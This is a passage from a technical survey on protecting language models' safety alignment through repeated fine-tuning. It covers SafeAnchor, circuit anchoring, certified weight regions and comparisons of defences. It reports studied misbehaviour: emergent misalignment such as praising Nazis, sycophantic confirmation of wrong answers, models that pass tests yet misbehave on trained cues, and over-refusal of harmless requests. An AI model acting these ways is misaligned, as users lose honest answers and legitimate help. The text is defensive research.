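The harmful changes might also have a stable direction. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (Poppi and Lukas, 2026) describes benign fine-tuning as a form of reversion, much as Ji and colleagues do. If training keeps moving a model back in roughly the same direction, a direction computed once could stay useful for longer.

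*ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. (This is not the Qi group that studied fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly.) The method computes the gradient of a safety score and keeps its strongest components. During training, it shrinks the parts of each task update that would lower safety along those components. It periodically recomputes the components and, each time, takes a small step that improves safety.

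The cosine similarity between the old and new components fell gradually during training, but was still above 0.8 after 16 steps in all 16 combinations of four models and four tasks. At a cosine of 0.8, up to 36% of the new components' squared length could lie outside the old subspace. Some of the change may be noise from estimating the gradient.

Recomputing the subspace less often made the models less safe. After maths training, the average attack success rate was 5.3% with recomputation every 4 steps, 7.3% with every 16 and 11.7% with every 24. Maths accuracy at the same intervals was 90.2%, 92.0% and 92.1%. Longer intervals also meant fewer safety-improving steps, so these figures don't show how much of the harm came from an outdated subspace and how much from less safety training.

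In the ablation, the average attack success rate across eight combinations of model and task was 32.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 12.0% with the full method but no recomputation, and 7.8% with recomputation. Most of the improvement therefore came without recomputation. Here too, the remaining difference may come partly from the extra safety steps that accompany recomputation. Testing a version that recomputed the components without those steps would show how much comes from keeping the subspace up to date.

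## Protecting a model through many successive updates

Researchers tested most of the defences above on a single round of fine-tuning. A model that keeps learning goes through many rounds, and losses of safety too small to notice in one round can add up to a large loss over ten. Three recent methods address repeated fine-tuning. SafeAnchor updates its protected subspace after each new domain. Circuit-Anchored Evolution holds a set of internal features steady while a model trains itself. CertAlign confines the weights to a region in which earlier behaviour is provably preserved.

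### How drift adds up

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues estimate the alignment lost through a weight change δ as ½δᵀFδ, the same Fisher estimate that Springer and colleagues use. Over a sequence of updates, δ is the total change since the aligned model, so the loss depends on how far the updates point in the same direction. Suppose F is 100 along one direction and every round moves the weights 0.1 along it. The loss is 0.5 after one round and 4.5 after three, nine times as much. If the three rounds instead move the weights 0.1 along each of three perpendicular directions that are equally sensitive, the loss is 1.5.

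Batra and colleagues also define a safe region, an ellipsoid containing every change whose estimated damage to alignment stays below a limit. To limit drift over a whole sequence of updates, the ellipsoid must stay centred on the aligned model, for the same reason as an EWC anchor.

*SafeAnchor* reports safety scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat as it was trained with LoRA on medicine, law and code in turn, using 5,000 examples and three epochs for each. The researchers later added finance and science. The safety score averages three tests: refusal of harmful requests on HarmBench, truthfulness on TruthfulQA, and freedom from social bias on BBQ. The table shows the score after each domain. In the second row, safety examples made up a tenth of the training data.

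| Method | Before | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With ordinary LoRA, the first three domains lowered the score by 13.1, 16.8 and 17.9 points. The total drop after three domains was 3.6 times the drop after one, much closer to the threefold growth of perpendicular updates than to the ninefold growth of aligned ones. The comparison is loose because a test score need not change in proportion to the estimated loss. Intermediate scores are also available for only one order of the domains, so the drops might have grown because code does more damage than medicine. Final scores with ordinary LoRA were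 between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders of the first three domains.

Refusal makes up a third of the score, so a model that stopped refusing entirely would lose at most 33.3 points from that alone. Ordinary LoRA lost 47.8 points over three domains and 66.5 over five, so truthfulness and bias must also have worsened substantially. The paper doesn't report the three parts separately, which makes it hard to compare these results with the refusal rates in other studies.

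### How SafeAnchor works

SafeAnchor combines a protected subspace, a KL penalty and a repair step:

1. Compute gradients on 500 safety examples, which pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. For each layer's adapter, build the Fisher matrix and keep the leading eigenvectors that together hold 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues.
2. While training on a new domain, remove the part of the task gradient that lies in this subspace, then add a fraction α of it back.
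3. Add a KL penalty that compares the model's outputs on the safety prompts with its outputs at the end of the previous domain.
4. After the domain, measure the refusal rate on 200 HarmBench prompts. If it is below 95% of the original rate, train for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety examples and domain data, and repeat this once if necessary.
5. Recompute the eigenvectors on the updated model, merge them with the old ones and start the next domain.

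The fraction α in the second step depends on how sensitive the layer is:

α = max(0, 1 − λ tr(F))

Here tr(F) is the sum of the layer's Fisher eigenvalues, and λ is 0.5. If the sum is 2 or more, α is zero and the projection is strict. If the sum is 0.5, α is 0.75. With the first axis protected, a gradient of (3, 4) then becomes (2.25, 4) instead of the (0, 4) that strict projection would give.

The KL penalty measures only the drift since the previous domain, so, like any reset anchor, it lets small changes accumulate. Only the refusal test compares the model with the original. SafeAnchor doesn't project the penalty's gradient, because that gradient must be able to move the weights along the safety directions.

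SafeAnchor merges the old and new directions by placing them side by side, applying SVD and keeping enough components to hold 90% of the total squared length. If an old direction and a new one have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their average holds 95% of their combined squared length, so SafeAnchor keeps the average and drops the rest. This stops the subspace from growing but leaves 5% of the old direction's squared length outside it. Each further merge reduces the influence of the directions from the original aligned model.

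SafeAnchor initialises new LoRA parameters for each domain, which could also make the old protected directions meaningless. Each direction is a list of changes to the entries of B and A, and the effect of a change to B depends on A. For example, changing B alters only the first column of the weight matrix when A = (1, 0), and only the second when A = (0, 1). The old directions therefore remain meaningful only if A starts from similar values each time.

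### What the ablations show

After training on three domains, SafeAnchor's safety score was 85.2, compared with 67.4 for SafeGrad, the strongest alternative. Its average score on the medical, legal and coding tests was 61.4, close to ordinary LoRA's 62.7. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the safety score fell from 88.7 to 82.6 with SafeAnchor and to 39.2 with ordinary LoRA. With SafeAnchor, the Llama model also refused 78.4% of harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes, compared with 31.2% with ordinary LoRA, although the attack ran for only 20 optimisation steps instead of the usual 500.

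The next table shows what each part of the method contributed on Llama. All values are averages over five runs.

| Version | Safety score | Domain score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Relaxed projection and KL penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Full SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Full SafeAnchor without subspace updates | 80.1 | 61.0 |

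Projection provides most of the protection, and it needs very few directions. About eight eigenvectors per layer hold 90% of the Fisher total, although an adapter in the layers examined has 131,072 entries. If the task gradient were spread evenly over those entries, blocking eight directions would remove 0.006% of its squared length. In fact, strict projection lowered the domain score by 4.4 points, about 18% of what ordinary LoRA gained from training. The task gradients must therefore overlap with the protected directions far more than they would by chance. The safety examples may explain some of this overlap. They include helpful answers to harmless prompts, so the leading directions probably matter for ordinary answers too.

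Relaxed projection was safer than strict projection, which is surprising because strict projection blocks all change along the protected directions, to first order. The difference of 2.8 points is about four times its standard error across runs, so it is unlikely to be noise. Strict projection may make the model learn through larger changes in other directions, which damage safety through curvature. It also blocks updates that would have improved safety, since it ignores their sign. Finally, it may have harmed general competence, on which truthfulness and bias may depend. Separate refusal scores for the two versions would help distinguish these explanations.

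The last row of the table gives evidence that protection can go out of date, since the safety score was 5.1 points lower without subspace updates. This evidence is cleaner than ASCENT's ablation, where recomputing the subspace also meant taking extra safety steps. But the model still scored 80.1 with a subspace that was computed once and never updated, so outdated directions account for a small part of the damage that an unprotected model suffers over three domains. The directions also changed slowly. The average cosine similarity between the subspaces before and after a domain was between 0.87 and 0.91, and the similarity between the first and last subspaces was 0.82. If these are the merged subspaces, as the notation implies, the comparison understates the change, because each merged subspace includes the old directions.

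The evidence for the repair step is confusing. The researchers report three repairs in 15 domain changes, which raised the refusal rate from 86.2% to 88.9% on average. A refusal rate on 200 prompts has to be a multiple of 0.5%, but they give values of 86.4% and 88.7% for the one repair after legal training. They also compute the trigger as 95% of 91.4, the starting composite safety score. If they monitored the composite score, the trigger was 86.83, and an average final score of 85.2 means that some runs ended below it without a successful repair. Yet they report that every repair brought the score back above the trigger.

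SafeAnchor slows drift but doesn't stop it. The safety score fell by about two points per domain and had not levelled off by the fifth. At that rate, SafeAnchor would take about 24 domains to lose as much safety as ordinary LoRA lost in three. These results all come from one preprint and two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. The comparison with other methods also depends on how the researchers adapted those methods to a sequence of domains. O-LoRA, for example, gained only five points over ordinary LoRA here, but it roughly halved the attack success rate in the sample-selection experiments. An independent team would need to rerun SafeAnchor before developers could rely on the size of its advantage.

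### Circuit-Anchored Evolution

People chose all the data in the SafeAnchor experiments, but Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, protect models that generate their own training data. They used two self-evolution algorithms, Absolute-Zero and EVOL-RL. In Absolute-Zero, a model proposes and solves its own tasks. In EVOL-RL, the model writes several answers to each reasoning problem, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

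The researchers first measured the damage without protection. They ran both algorithms for 500 steps on three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and tested refusal on 520 harmful requests. Refusal rates started at 96% to 99%, fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and ended at roughly 70% to 75%. These results fill a gap left by Shao and colleagues, whose Absolute-Zero models started from base and coding models with less alignment to lose.

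Circuit-Anchored Evolution protects the models' internal features instead of their weights. It obtains these features from a transcoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Most features are zero on any given prompt, and many are easier to interpret than single activations. The researchers scored each feature f by multiplying its activation by its effect on the log-probability of refusal:

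score = f · ∂ log p(refusal) / ∂f

A feature with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.3 scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The method averages each feature's scores over harmful prompts and keeps the features whose average is above a threshold. It does this separately for three datasets, which have 1,429 prompts in total. The features kept for all three datasets form the safety circuit, which contains 1.2% to 1.8% of all features.

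Each step of self-evolution then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient that improves the model's reward on its own tasks.
2. Run 64 reference prompts through the current model and the unchanged transcoders to get the activations of the circuit's features.
3. Compute the anchor loss, which grows as these activations depart from those of the original model.
4. Subtract the gradient of the anchor loss, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward gradient and update the model.

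The anchor loss sums one KL divergence per feature. A KL divergence compares probability distributions, but an activation is a single number, so the paper's appendix gives two ways to define the loss. One converts the activations into probabilities. The other treats each activation as the mean of a normal distribution with variance σ², which makes the divergence (f − f₀)²/2σ², where f₀ is the original activation. This second version is representation matching restricted to the circuit, so it avoids penalising changes unrelated to refusal. The gradient formula in the main text matches neither version, so it is unclear which penalty the experiments used. Liu and colleagues also don't specify whether the reference prompts are harmful.

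Because the target activations always come from the original model, small changes can't reset the standard as they do with SafeAnchor's KL penalty.

### Results on self-evolving models

With the anchor loss, the refusal rate stayed above 95% for all three models and both algorithms, and capability improved about as much as it did without protection. A safety reward model, which penalised unsafe answers during training, prevented only part of the decline in refusals and reduced the gains in capability.

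| Model and training | Refusal, unprotected | Refusal, anchored | Capability, unprotected | Capability, anchored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.85% | 98.47% | 64.72% | 64.58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.24% | 95.81% | 45.82% | 45.37% |

The second test is the best available evidence that the anchor works over a long run. Refusal in the unprotected model fell from 75.38% after 500 steps to 61.24% after 5,000, so most of the damage came early and the rest accumulated slowly. The table shows that anchoring reduced capability only slightly, but it doesn't include capability before self-evolution, so we can't tell how much either model learned.

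Several details of the results need checking. A refusal rate of 69.85% on 520 requests would mean between 363 and 364 refusals, so it can't come from a single test run, and the researchers don't describe any averaging. The same figure also appears as the unprotected result for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The description of the main experiment gives λ as 0.1, but a later analysis gives it as 0.8 and shows a refusal rate of only about 90% at 0.5. A rate above 95% therefore seems to require the larger value.

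That matters because larger values also made the models refuse more harmless requests. At 0.8, the Llama model's over-refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions was "below 18%". If the true rate is close to that limit, the model refuses about one in six everyday requests, which few developers would accept. The text gives no rate for the original model, so we don't know how much of the over-refusal was caused by anchoring.

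Liu and colleagues claim that anchoring needs much less computation than a safety reward model, which has to process every answer the model generates. This is plausible, but they report no timings. Anchoring also adds computation, since every training step includes a pass through the model on the reference prompts and a gradient for the anchor loss.

### A guarantee with a condition

Liu and colleagues prove that if the anchor loss is at most ε, the average probability of refusal changes by at most C√ε. The theorem doesn't show that training will keep the anchor loss that small. A strong enough reward can outweigh the anchor loss, just as a steep task loss can outweigh an EWC penalty.

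The constant C may also make the guarantee too weak to be useful, because it grows with the square root of the number of features in the circuit. If the circuit has 10,000 features and the other constants in the formula are 1, C is about 71. The anchor loss would then have to stay below 0.0000005 to guarantee a change of no more than five percentage points. The researchers don't estimate the constants for a real model.

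The proof also assumes that refusal depends only on the circuit's features. In the researchers' own test on Llama, setting those features to zero lowered refusal from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing a random set of the same size moved it by at most about eight points. The circuit clearly matters, but the model still refused about half of the requests without it, and training could weaken whatever produces those refusals. As with frozen layers, later layers could also stop using the circuit's output, and the anchor loss would not detect it.

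Circuit-Anchored Evolution finds its circuit once and never updates it. Liu and colleagues justify this with an earlier finding that fine-tuning largely preserves the structure of circuits. However, Yu and colleagues found that refusal circuits changed gradually from one checkpoint to the next and differed greatly between searches on the same checkpoint. But their models were undergoing safety training, which deliberately changes refusal, and their circuits consisted of weights. SafeAnchor's subspaces also changed over three domains, and safety was lower when they were not updated.

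A fixed set of features may stay useful for longer than a fixed subspace of weights, because the method measures the features again in the current model at every step. The result after 5,000 steps supports this. However, the transcoders learned to describe the original model, and their features may describe a heavily trained one less well. Tracing the circuit again after self-evolution and comparing it with the original could test both possibilities.

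### Certified regions

A certificate replaces the estimate of drift with a proof that every set of weights in a region keeps the protected behaviour within a certified limit. The behaviour therefore survives any number of updates, as long as training stays in the region. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment* (Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, ICML 2026) presents CertAlign, a method that constructs such a region for reinforcement learning agents. Every policy in the region provably keeps the behaviour learned on an earlier task. The researchers tested CertAlign in Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a small grid without falling into holes, and Lunar Lander, where it lands a simulated spacecraft. They report that no other method they compared preserved the earlier behaviour both provably and in practice, and that the agents could still learn something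 new.

The same researchers describe a closely related method in more detail. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, start with a safe agent and a rule that labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe. In Frozen Lake, for example, stepping from a neighbouring square into a hole is unsafe. The method then has three stages:

1. List every state in which at least one action is unsafe, together with the safe actions there.
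2. Find the largest box around the agent's weights, with a separate allowed range for each weight, in which the agent provably chooses a safe action in all of these states.
3. Train on the new task, and after every update move any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

If a weight must stay between 0.4 and 0.6 and an update takes it to 0.63, the method sets it to 0.6. It does this after the optimiser step, so Adam's rescaling can't leave the weight outside that range.

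The proof relies on a threshold of M/(1 + M), where M is the number of safe actions in a state. If the combined probability of the safe actions is above this threshold, at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + M), and every unsafe action has a probability below that. With three safe actions and one unsafe action, the threshold is 0.75. At a combined probability of 0.76, the best safe action has a probability of at least 0.253 and the unsafe action has 0.24, so an agent that always takes the most probable action chooses a safe one.

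To check a whole box at once, the researchers pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. With an input of 2 and a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If the next weight is between 0.9 and 1.1, the final output lies between 0.72 and 1.32. If the low end of the resulting range is above the threshold, every network in the box is safe.

The next table shows results, averaged over ten runs, after SafeAdapt agents learned a second Frozen Lake map. The first two columns measure safety on the original map.

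| Method | Dangerous states handled safely | Episodes with no unsafe action | Reward on new map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The unprotected agent does much better in the first column than in the second because a few unsafe choices were enough to ruin most episodes. SafeAdapt's certificate covers only safety, so an agent can still lose skill at its original task. In a second game, where agents collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, the agent avoided the poisoned apples, but its reward on the original task fell from 1.96 to 0.91.

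*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) developed the underlying framework and extended it to sequences in which every task needs protection. The method computes a box for each task and keeps the weights inside all the boxes. If the first task allows a weight to vary from 0.40 to 0.60 and the second from 0.55 to 0.75, only the range from 0.55 to 0.60 remains. The guarantees don't weaken as tasks arrive, but the room for new learning can only shrink. A developer who wants to protect only alignment needs one box, which stays the same size.

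The main obstacle to scaling is that the calculated ranges become too wide. Suppose a value between 0.8 and 1.2 passes along two paths and a later layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always zero, but a calculation that treats the copies as independent gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. Such errors grow with the depth and width of the network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks the ranges allowed for the early layers' parameters may become so narrow that those layers are effectively frozen. In one of their image experiments, they trained every layer of an 18-layer network on the first task but only the final layer on later tasks.

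SafeAdapt also has to list every dangerous state, which is possible on a small grid but not for all the prompts a language model might receive. The framework of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can use a sample instead, and its guarantee then holds with high probability for the average over similar inputs. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the certified error rate on the sample must be at least 3.9 percentage points below the developer's limit. Such a guarantee would cover the average refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests, but not a jailbreak designed to be unlike the sample.

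A certificate also needs an exact definition of safe behaviour. A rule can label a step into a hole as unsafe, but whether a language model's answer is harmful depends on the whole text, which the model produces one token at a time. SafeAdapt also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, whereas language models often sample tokens according to their probabilities. Certifying a refusal would therefore require bounding the total probability of all harmful answers.

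## What protection costs in learning

Every defence against alignment drift restricts how a model can change, so each may also make the model worse at learning. Papers that introduce these defences usually compare them with a few alternatives under conditions that suit the new method. A few studies have tested several families of defences under the same conditions, which gives a better estimate of how much each one reduces learning in exchange for safety.

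### Several families on one model

*Unforgotten Safety* first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless questions that sounded dangerous. It then used LoRA to train the model for three epochs on school maths, film reviews or Python code. The paper averaged the attack success rate over three sets of harmful requests.

The comparison included EWC, A-GEM, dark experience replay, refresh learning, MagMax and a version of learning without forgetting that matches hidden states. Refresh learning replays refusals and adds a brief, noisy unlearning step before each update. MagMax merges models after training by keeping, for each weight, the larger of the changes from safety training and the new task.

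Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate after training on harmless data, then the task score.

| Method | School maths | Film reviews | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
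| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% |

The maths test had 500 problems, so the gap between 24.8% and 22.0% is 14 problems and could be noise. With EWC, the model solved 14 of the 164 code problems instead of 34, a drop too large to be noise. On maths, EWC barely lowered the score but protected alignment poorly, so its penalty seems to have been too weak for maths and too strong for code.

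The three safest methods had an advantage because they could use stored safety examples throughout training, though these amounted to only 5% of the size of the task data. EWC had only the importance estimates it computed beforehand.

A-GEM did better than expected, given that its safety gradient is tiny when the model already refuses well. The refusals in this dataset are long and detailed, so the loss on them probably never came close to zero, and the gradient also grows once refusals start to weaken. But A-GEM performed badly when 10% of the task data was harmful. The next table gives the results on maths. Its last column shows how often the model refused harmless requests, averaged over three tests, for the methods the researchers checked.

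| Method | Attack success rate | Maths score | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4% | 23.0% | – |
| A-GEM | 16.6% | 20.6% | – |
| SafeInstr | 5.8% | 21.4% | – |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| Dark experience replay | 2.3% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 20.0% | 18.0% |

SafeGrad, which adds an alignment gradient to A-GEM's projection, kept harmful scores near 4% even when a quarter of the data was harmful. The models and tests differ, but the contrast suggests that much of SafeGrad's protection may come from the added gradient rather than the projection.

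The figures for learning without forgetting need checking, although it looks like the best compromise in this table. Its attack success rates are identical with and without harmful data on all three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%), which is an unlikely coincidence. With 20% harmful data, its attack success rate on maths rose to 55.6%, while dark experience replay stayed at 3.5%. On Mistral-7B, it also lowered the maths score from 49.8% to 36.6%, while dark experience replay lowered it by only 1.6 points.

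### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't rule out over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers usually test for over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Task scores rarely reveal it, because maths problems and film reviews don't sound dangerous.

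*Unforgotten Safety* doesn't report the aligned model's over-refusal rate before fine-tuning. Since dark experience replay preserves earlier behaviour, the model could already have had the 14.4% rate reported with that method. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, also report the starting rate. They trained two chat models in successive stages on code, German summaries and science questions, and mixed the same 500 safety examples into each stage. These comprised 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers.

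The researchers used these examples in three ways. Supervised replay trained the model on the stored answers. Distillation trained it to match the original model's output scores, as dark experience replay does, without training on the text. The third method combined the two. The next table shows averages over three task orders. HarmBench measures attack success, and OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal using harmless prompts chosen because models tend to refuse them.

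| Training | Mistral-7B, attack success | Mistral-7B, over-refusal | Llama-3-8B, attack success | Llama-3-8B, over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

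Supervised replay made Mistral almost perfectly safe by this measure, but the model then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless prompts. On XSTest, an easier set, Llama's over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with supervised replay but was 4.5% with distillation. The task scores did not reflect these refusals, and Mistral's average score on code was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method.

The share of harmless requests among the safety examples affects the balance between over-refusal and resistance to attacks. In two task orders, the researchers raised this share from 30% to 50% for Mistral and used both training signals. Over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other, while attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%.

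*Scaling Arabic Safety Alignment by Regime Discovery* reports a more extreme version of the problem in models trained for safety in Arabic. Models trained only on refusals refused almost everything. Models trained on mixed data refused 90% to 93% of unsafe prompts and 14% to 23% of harmless ones, but only after the researchers had tuned the mixture, the order of the data and the choice of checkpoint.

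### Emergent misalignment and sycophancy

Harmful requests test only one kind of alignment. Models can also develop emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area starts to behave badly in others. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may go on to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods for learning a narrow behaviour without this spread. In their first experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on every other subject. The bad advice stood in for behaviour that is useful in one setting and dangerous elsewhere. A method scored well if the model gave bad medical advice and good answers to general questions. The methods could use about 300 examples of helpful, honest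 and harmless answers.

A KL penalty on those examples and direct preference optimisation gave the best trade-offs. Mixing the examples into the training data made general alignment slightly worse. Giving the examples more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods shown, and O-LoRA did so poorly that the researchers left it off the graphs.

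The gap between mixing and the KL penalty probably comes from the stored answers, which came from another source. Some were good only compared with a worse alternative, and mixing trains the model to imitate them, while the KL penalty does not. Mixing worked better with a larger and more varied safety dataset, so the poor result may be due more to these 300 examples than to the method.

The second experiment concerned sycophancy, here the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Azarbal and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer and asked whether it was right. The proposed answer was always correct, so these examples only showed the model agreeing. The model's maths improved, including on related problems not in the data, but it also began to confirm wrong answers that it could correct when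 asked directly. The sycophancy spread from maths to medical advice and capital cities.

The researchers used only examples in which the assistant corrects a user about a capital city as alignment data. Gradient projection gave the best combination of maths skill and honesty, while the KL penalty and representation matching also looked promising. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, even with six runs per method, so the order of the leading methods is uncertain. Safe LoRA did poorly again. The researchers suspect that the difference between the aligned and base weights captures refusal but not resistance to sycophancy, and that post-training may even increase sycophancy.

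O-LoRA's failure contrasts with its results in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, where it was one of the best methods for keeping refusals. EWC's results in that study were also uneven. It halved the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B, but left Llama-3.1-8B slightly less safe on HarmBench than ordinary training did (31.0% against 27.8%). How methods rank on one model and one behaviour therefore doesn't reliably predict how they will rank on another.

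### How far alignment data reach

Azarbal and colleagues tried alignment data on different subjects, including corrections about capital cities, and found that only examples about greatest common divisors stopped sycophancy on that subject. In general, the closer the alignment data were in meaning to the tested behaviour, the better they protected it.

The researchers reproduced the effect in a simpler setting. They taught the Gemma model to name a colour when given a point and a trigger word. The trigger words came from seven categories, including foods, animals, positive emotions and random strings of characters. After the model reached 100% accuracy, they trained it to use different colours for positive emotions only. It learned the new rule, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

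Next, they added 20 examples that used a single word from one other category. The model answered correctly for that word but not for most other words in the category. With five words, accuracy improved on the rest of the category and began to recover in others. Negative emotions were the hardest to protect, presumably because they are closest in meaning to positive emotions, the category the researchers had changed. Random strings recovered after a single word, which the researchers attribute to their distance from positive emotions. But these strings had followed a different colour rule from the start, which could also have made them easier to separate.

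The hardest behaviours to protect are therefore likely to be those most similar to the new task, where protection also conflicts most with learning.

### Learning something unfamiliar

A new task may require answers to which the original model gave very low probability, and a penalty on departures from that model could then block learning altogether. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, then measured how far the bad behaviour spread. They also trained the model on two harmless but unfamiliar tasks: algebra in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings, and answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

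One defence adds a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with a trait such as being evil, during training. This supplies the trait from outside, so the weights need to change less to produce it. Inoculation prompting does something similar by telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant. The researchers also mixed in 5% ordinary helpful examples, chosen either at random or because deliberately misaligned models predicted them much worse than the aligned model did. They removed refusals from the second set.

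The first two numeric columns below show averages over the four harmful datasets, and the algebra column shows results on the hardest version of the task.

| Method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained area | Swapped algebra | Faroese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.6% |
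| KL penalty on task data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Representation matching | 18.8% | 36.0% | 37.7% | 39.5% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 39.2% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% | 43.0% |
| Random helpful examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 40.9% |
| Selected helpful examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 38.5% | 40.3% |

The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the swapped algebra at all, yet it did no harm in Faroese. The order of the two models in the KL divergence may explain the difference. With the divergence defined earlier, a penalty strength of 0.1 would still let the right answer reach a probability of at least 0.91. Kaczér and colleagues instead put the trained model first, and that version grows without limit as the original model's probability for the right answer approaches zero. The original model would rule out the right answers in swapped algebra,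 but in Faroese it may only have been unsure.

Results for KL penalties seem to conflict partly because the studies applied the penalty to different prompts. Azarbal and colleagues applied it to alignment examples, where it protected general behaviour and did little to restrict learning of the medical task. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the task data, where it limited emergent misalignment. The drop from 35.7% to 19.2% in the trained area suggests that it did so partly by limiting how much the model learned from the bad examples. When the task data are harmless, such a penalty has much less harmful learning to block, which fits its weak results in the sample-selection experiments.

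Selected helpful examples gave the best balance on the 7-billion-parameter model. On the 32-billion-parameter version, the same 5% left 4% to 8% of general answers misaligned after the legal, medical and security training, so the larger model needed more examples. Each figure in the table comes from a single run. The low rates of general misalignment may also make some defences look more effective than they are. *Conditional misalignment* reports that after inoculation prompting, or later training on harmless data, models can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a question contains cues from the original training.

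The methods ranked differently under reinforcement learning. Training alone raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on school maths from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the persona vector at the strength used above, accuracy fell to 38.3%, well below the untrained model's. With 5% helpful examples, it reached 91.3%.

### Slower learning and extra computation

A low task score can mean that a model can no longer learn something or, as can happen with projection, that it needs more training. Comparisons that give every method the same number of epochs can't separate the two. Azarbal and colleagues noticed that longer training with a KL penalty improved its trade-off, so the penalty had probably delayed some of the learning rather than prevented it. A better measure would be the number of steps each method needs to reach a fixed score.

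Extra computation is easier to measure, but the published figures vary. Kaczér and colleagues call the overhead of a KL penalty negligible. With LoRA, the penalty needs little extra memory, because switching off the adapter restores the original model. But it requires another forward pass at each step, which would typically add between a third and a half to the computation. SafeGrad's KL version nearly quadrupled memory use over time. Choosing examples by gradient size added 51% to training time, and mixing in 5% more data adds about 5%. Computing a persona vector took less than an hour on one chip.

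These tradeoffs matter most to companies that fine-tune models for many customers. Both *Unforgotten Safety* and Kaczér and colleagues design their experiments around such a service, but neither reports results from a real one. Kaczér and colleagues argue that providers could readily adopt their method. The experiments measure the tradeoffs on models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and are not evidence that any developer uses these constraints in production.

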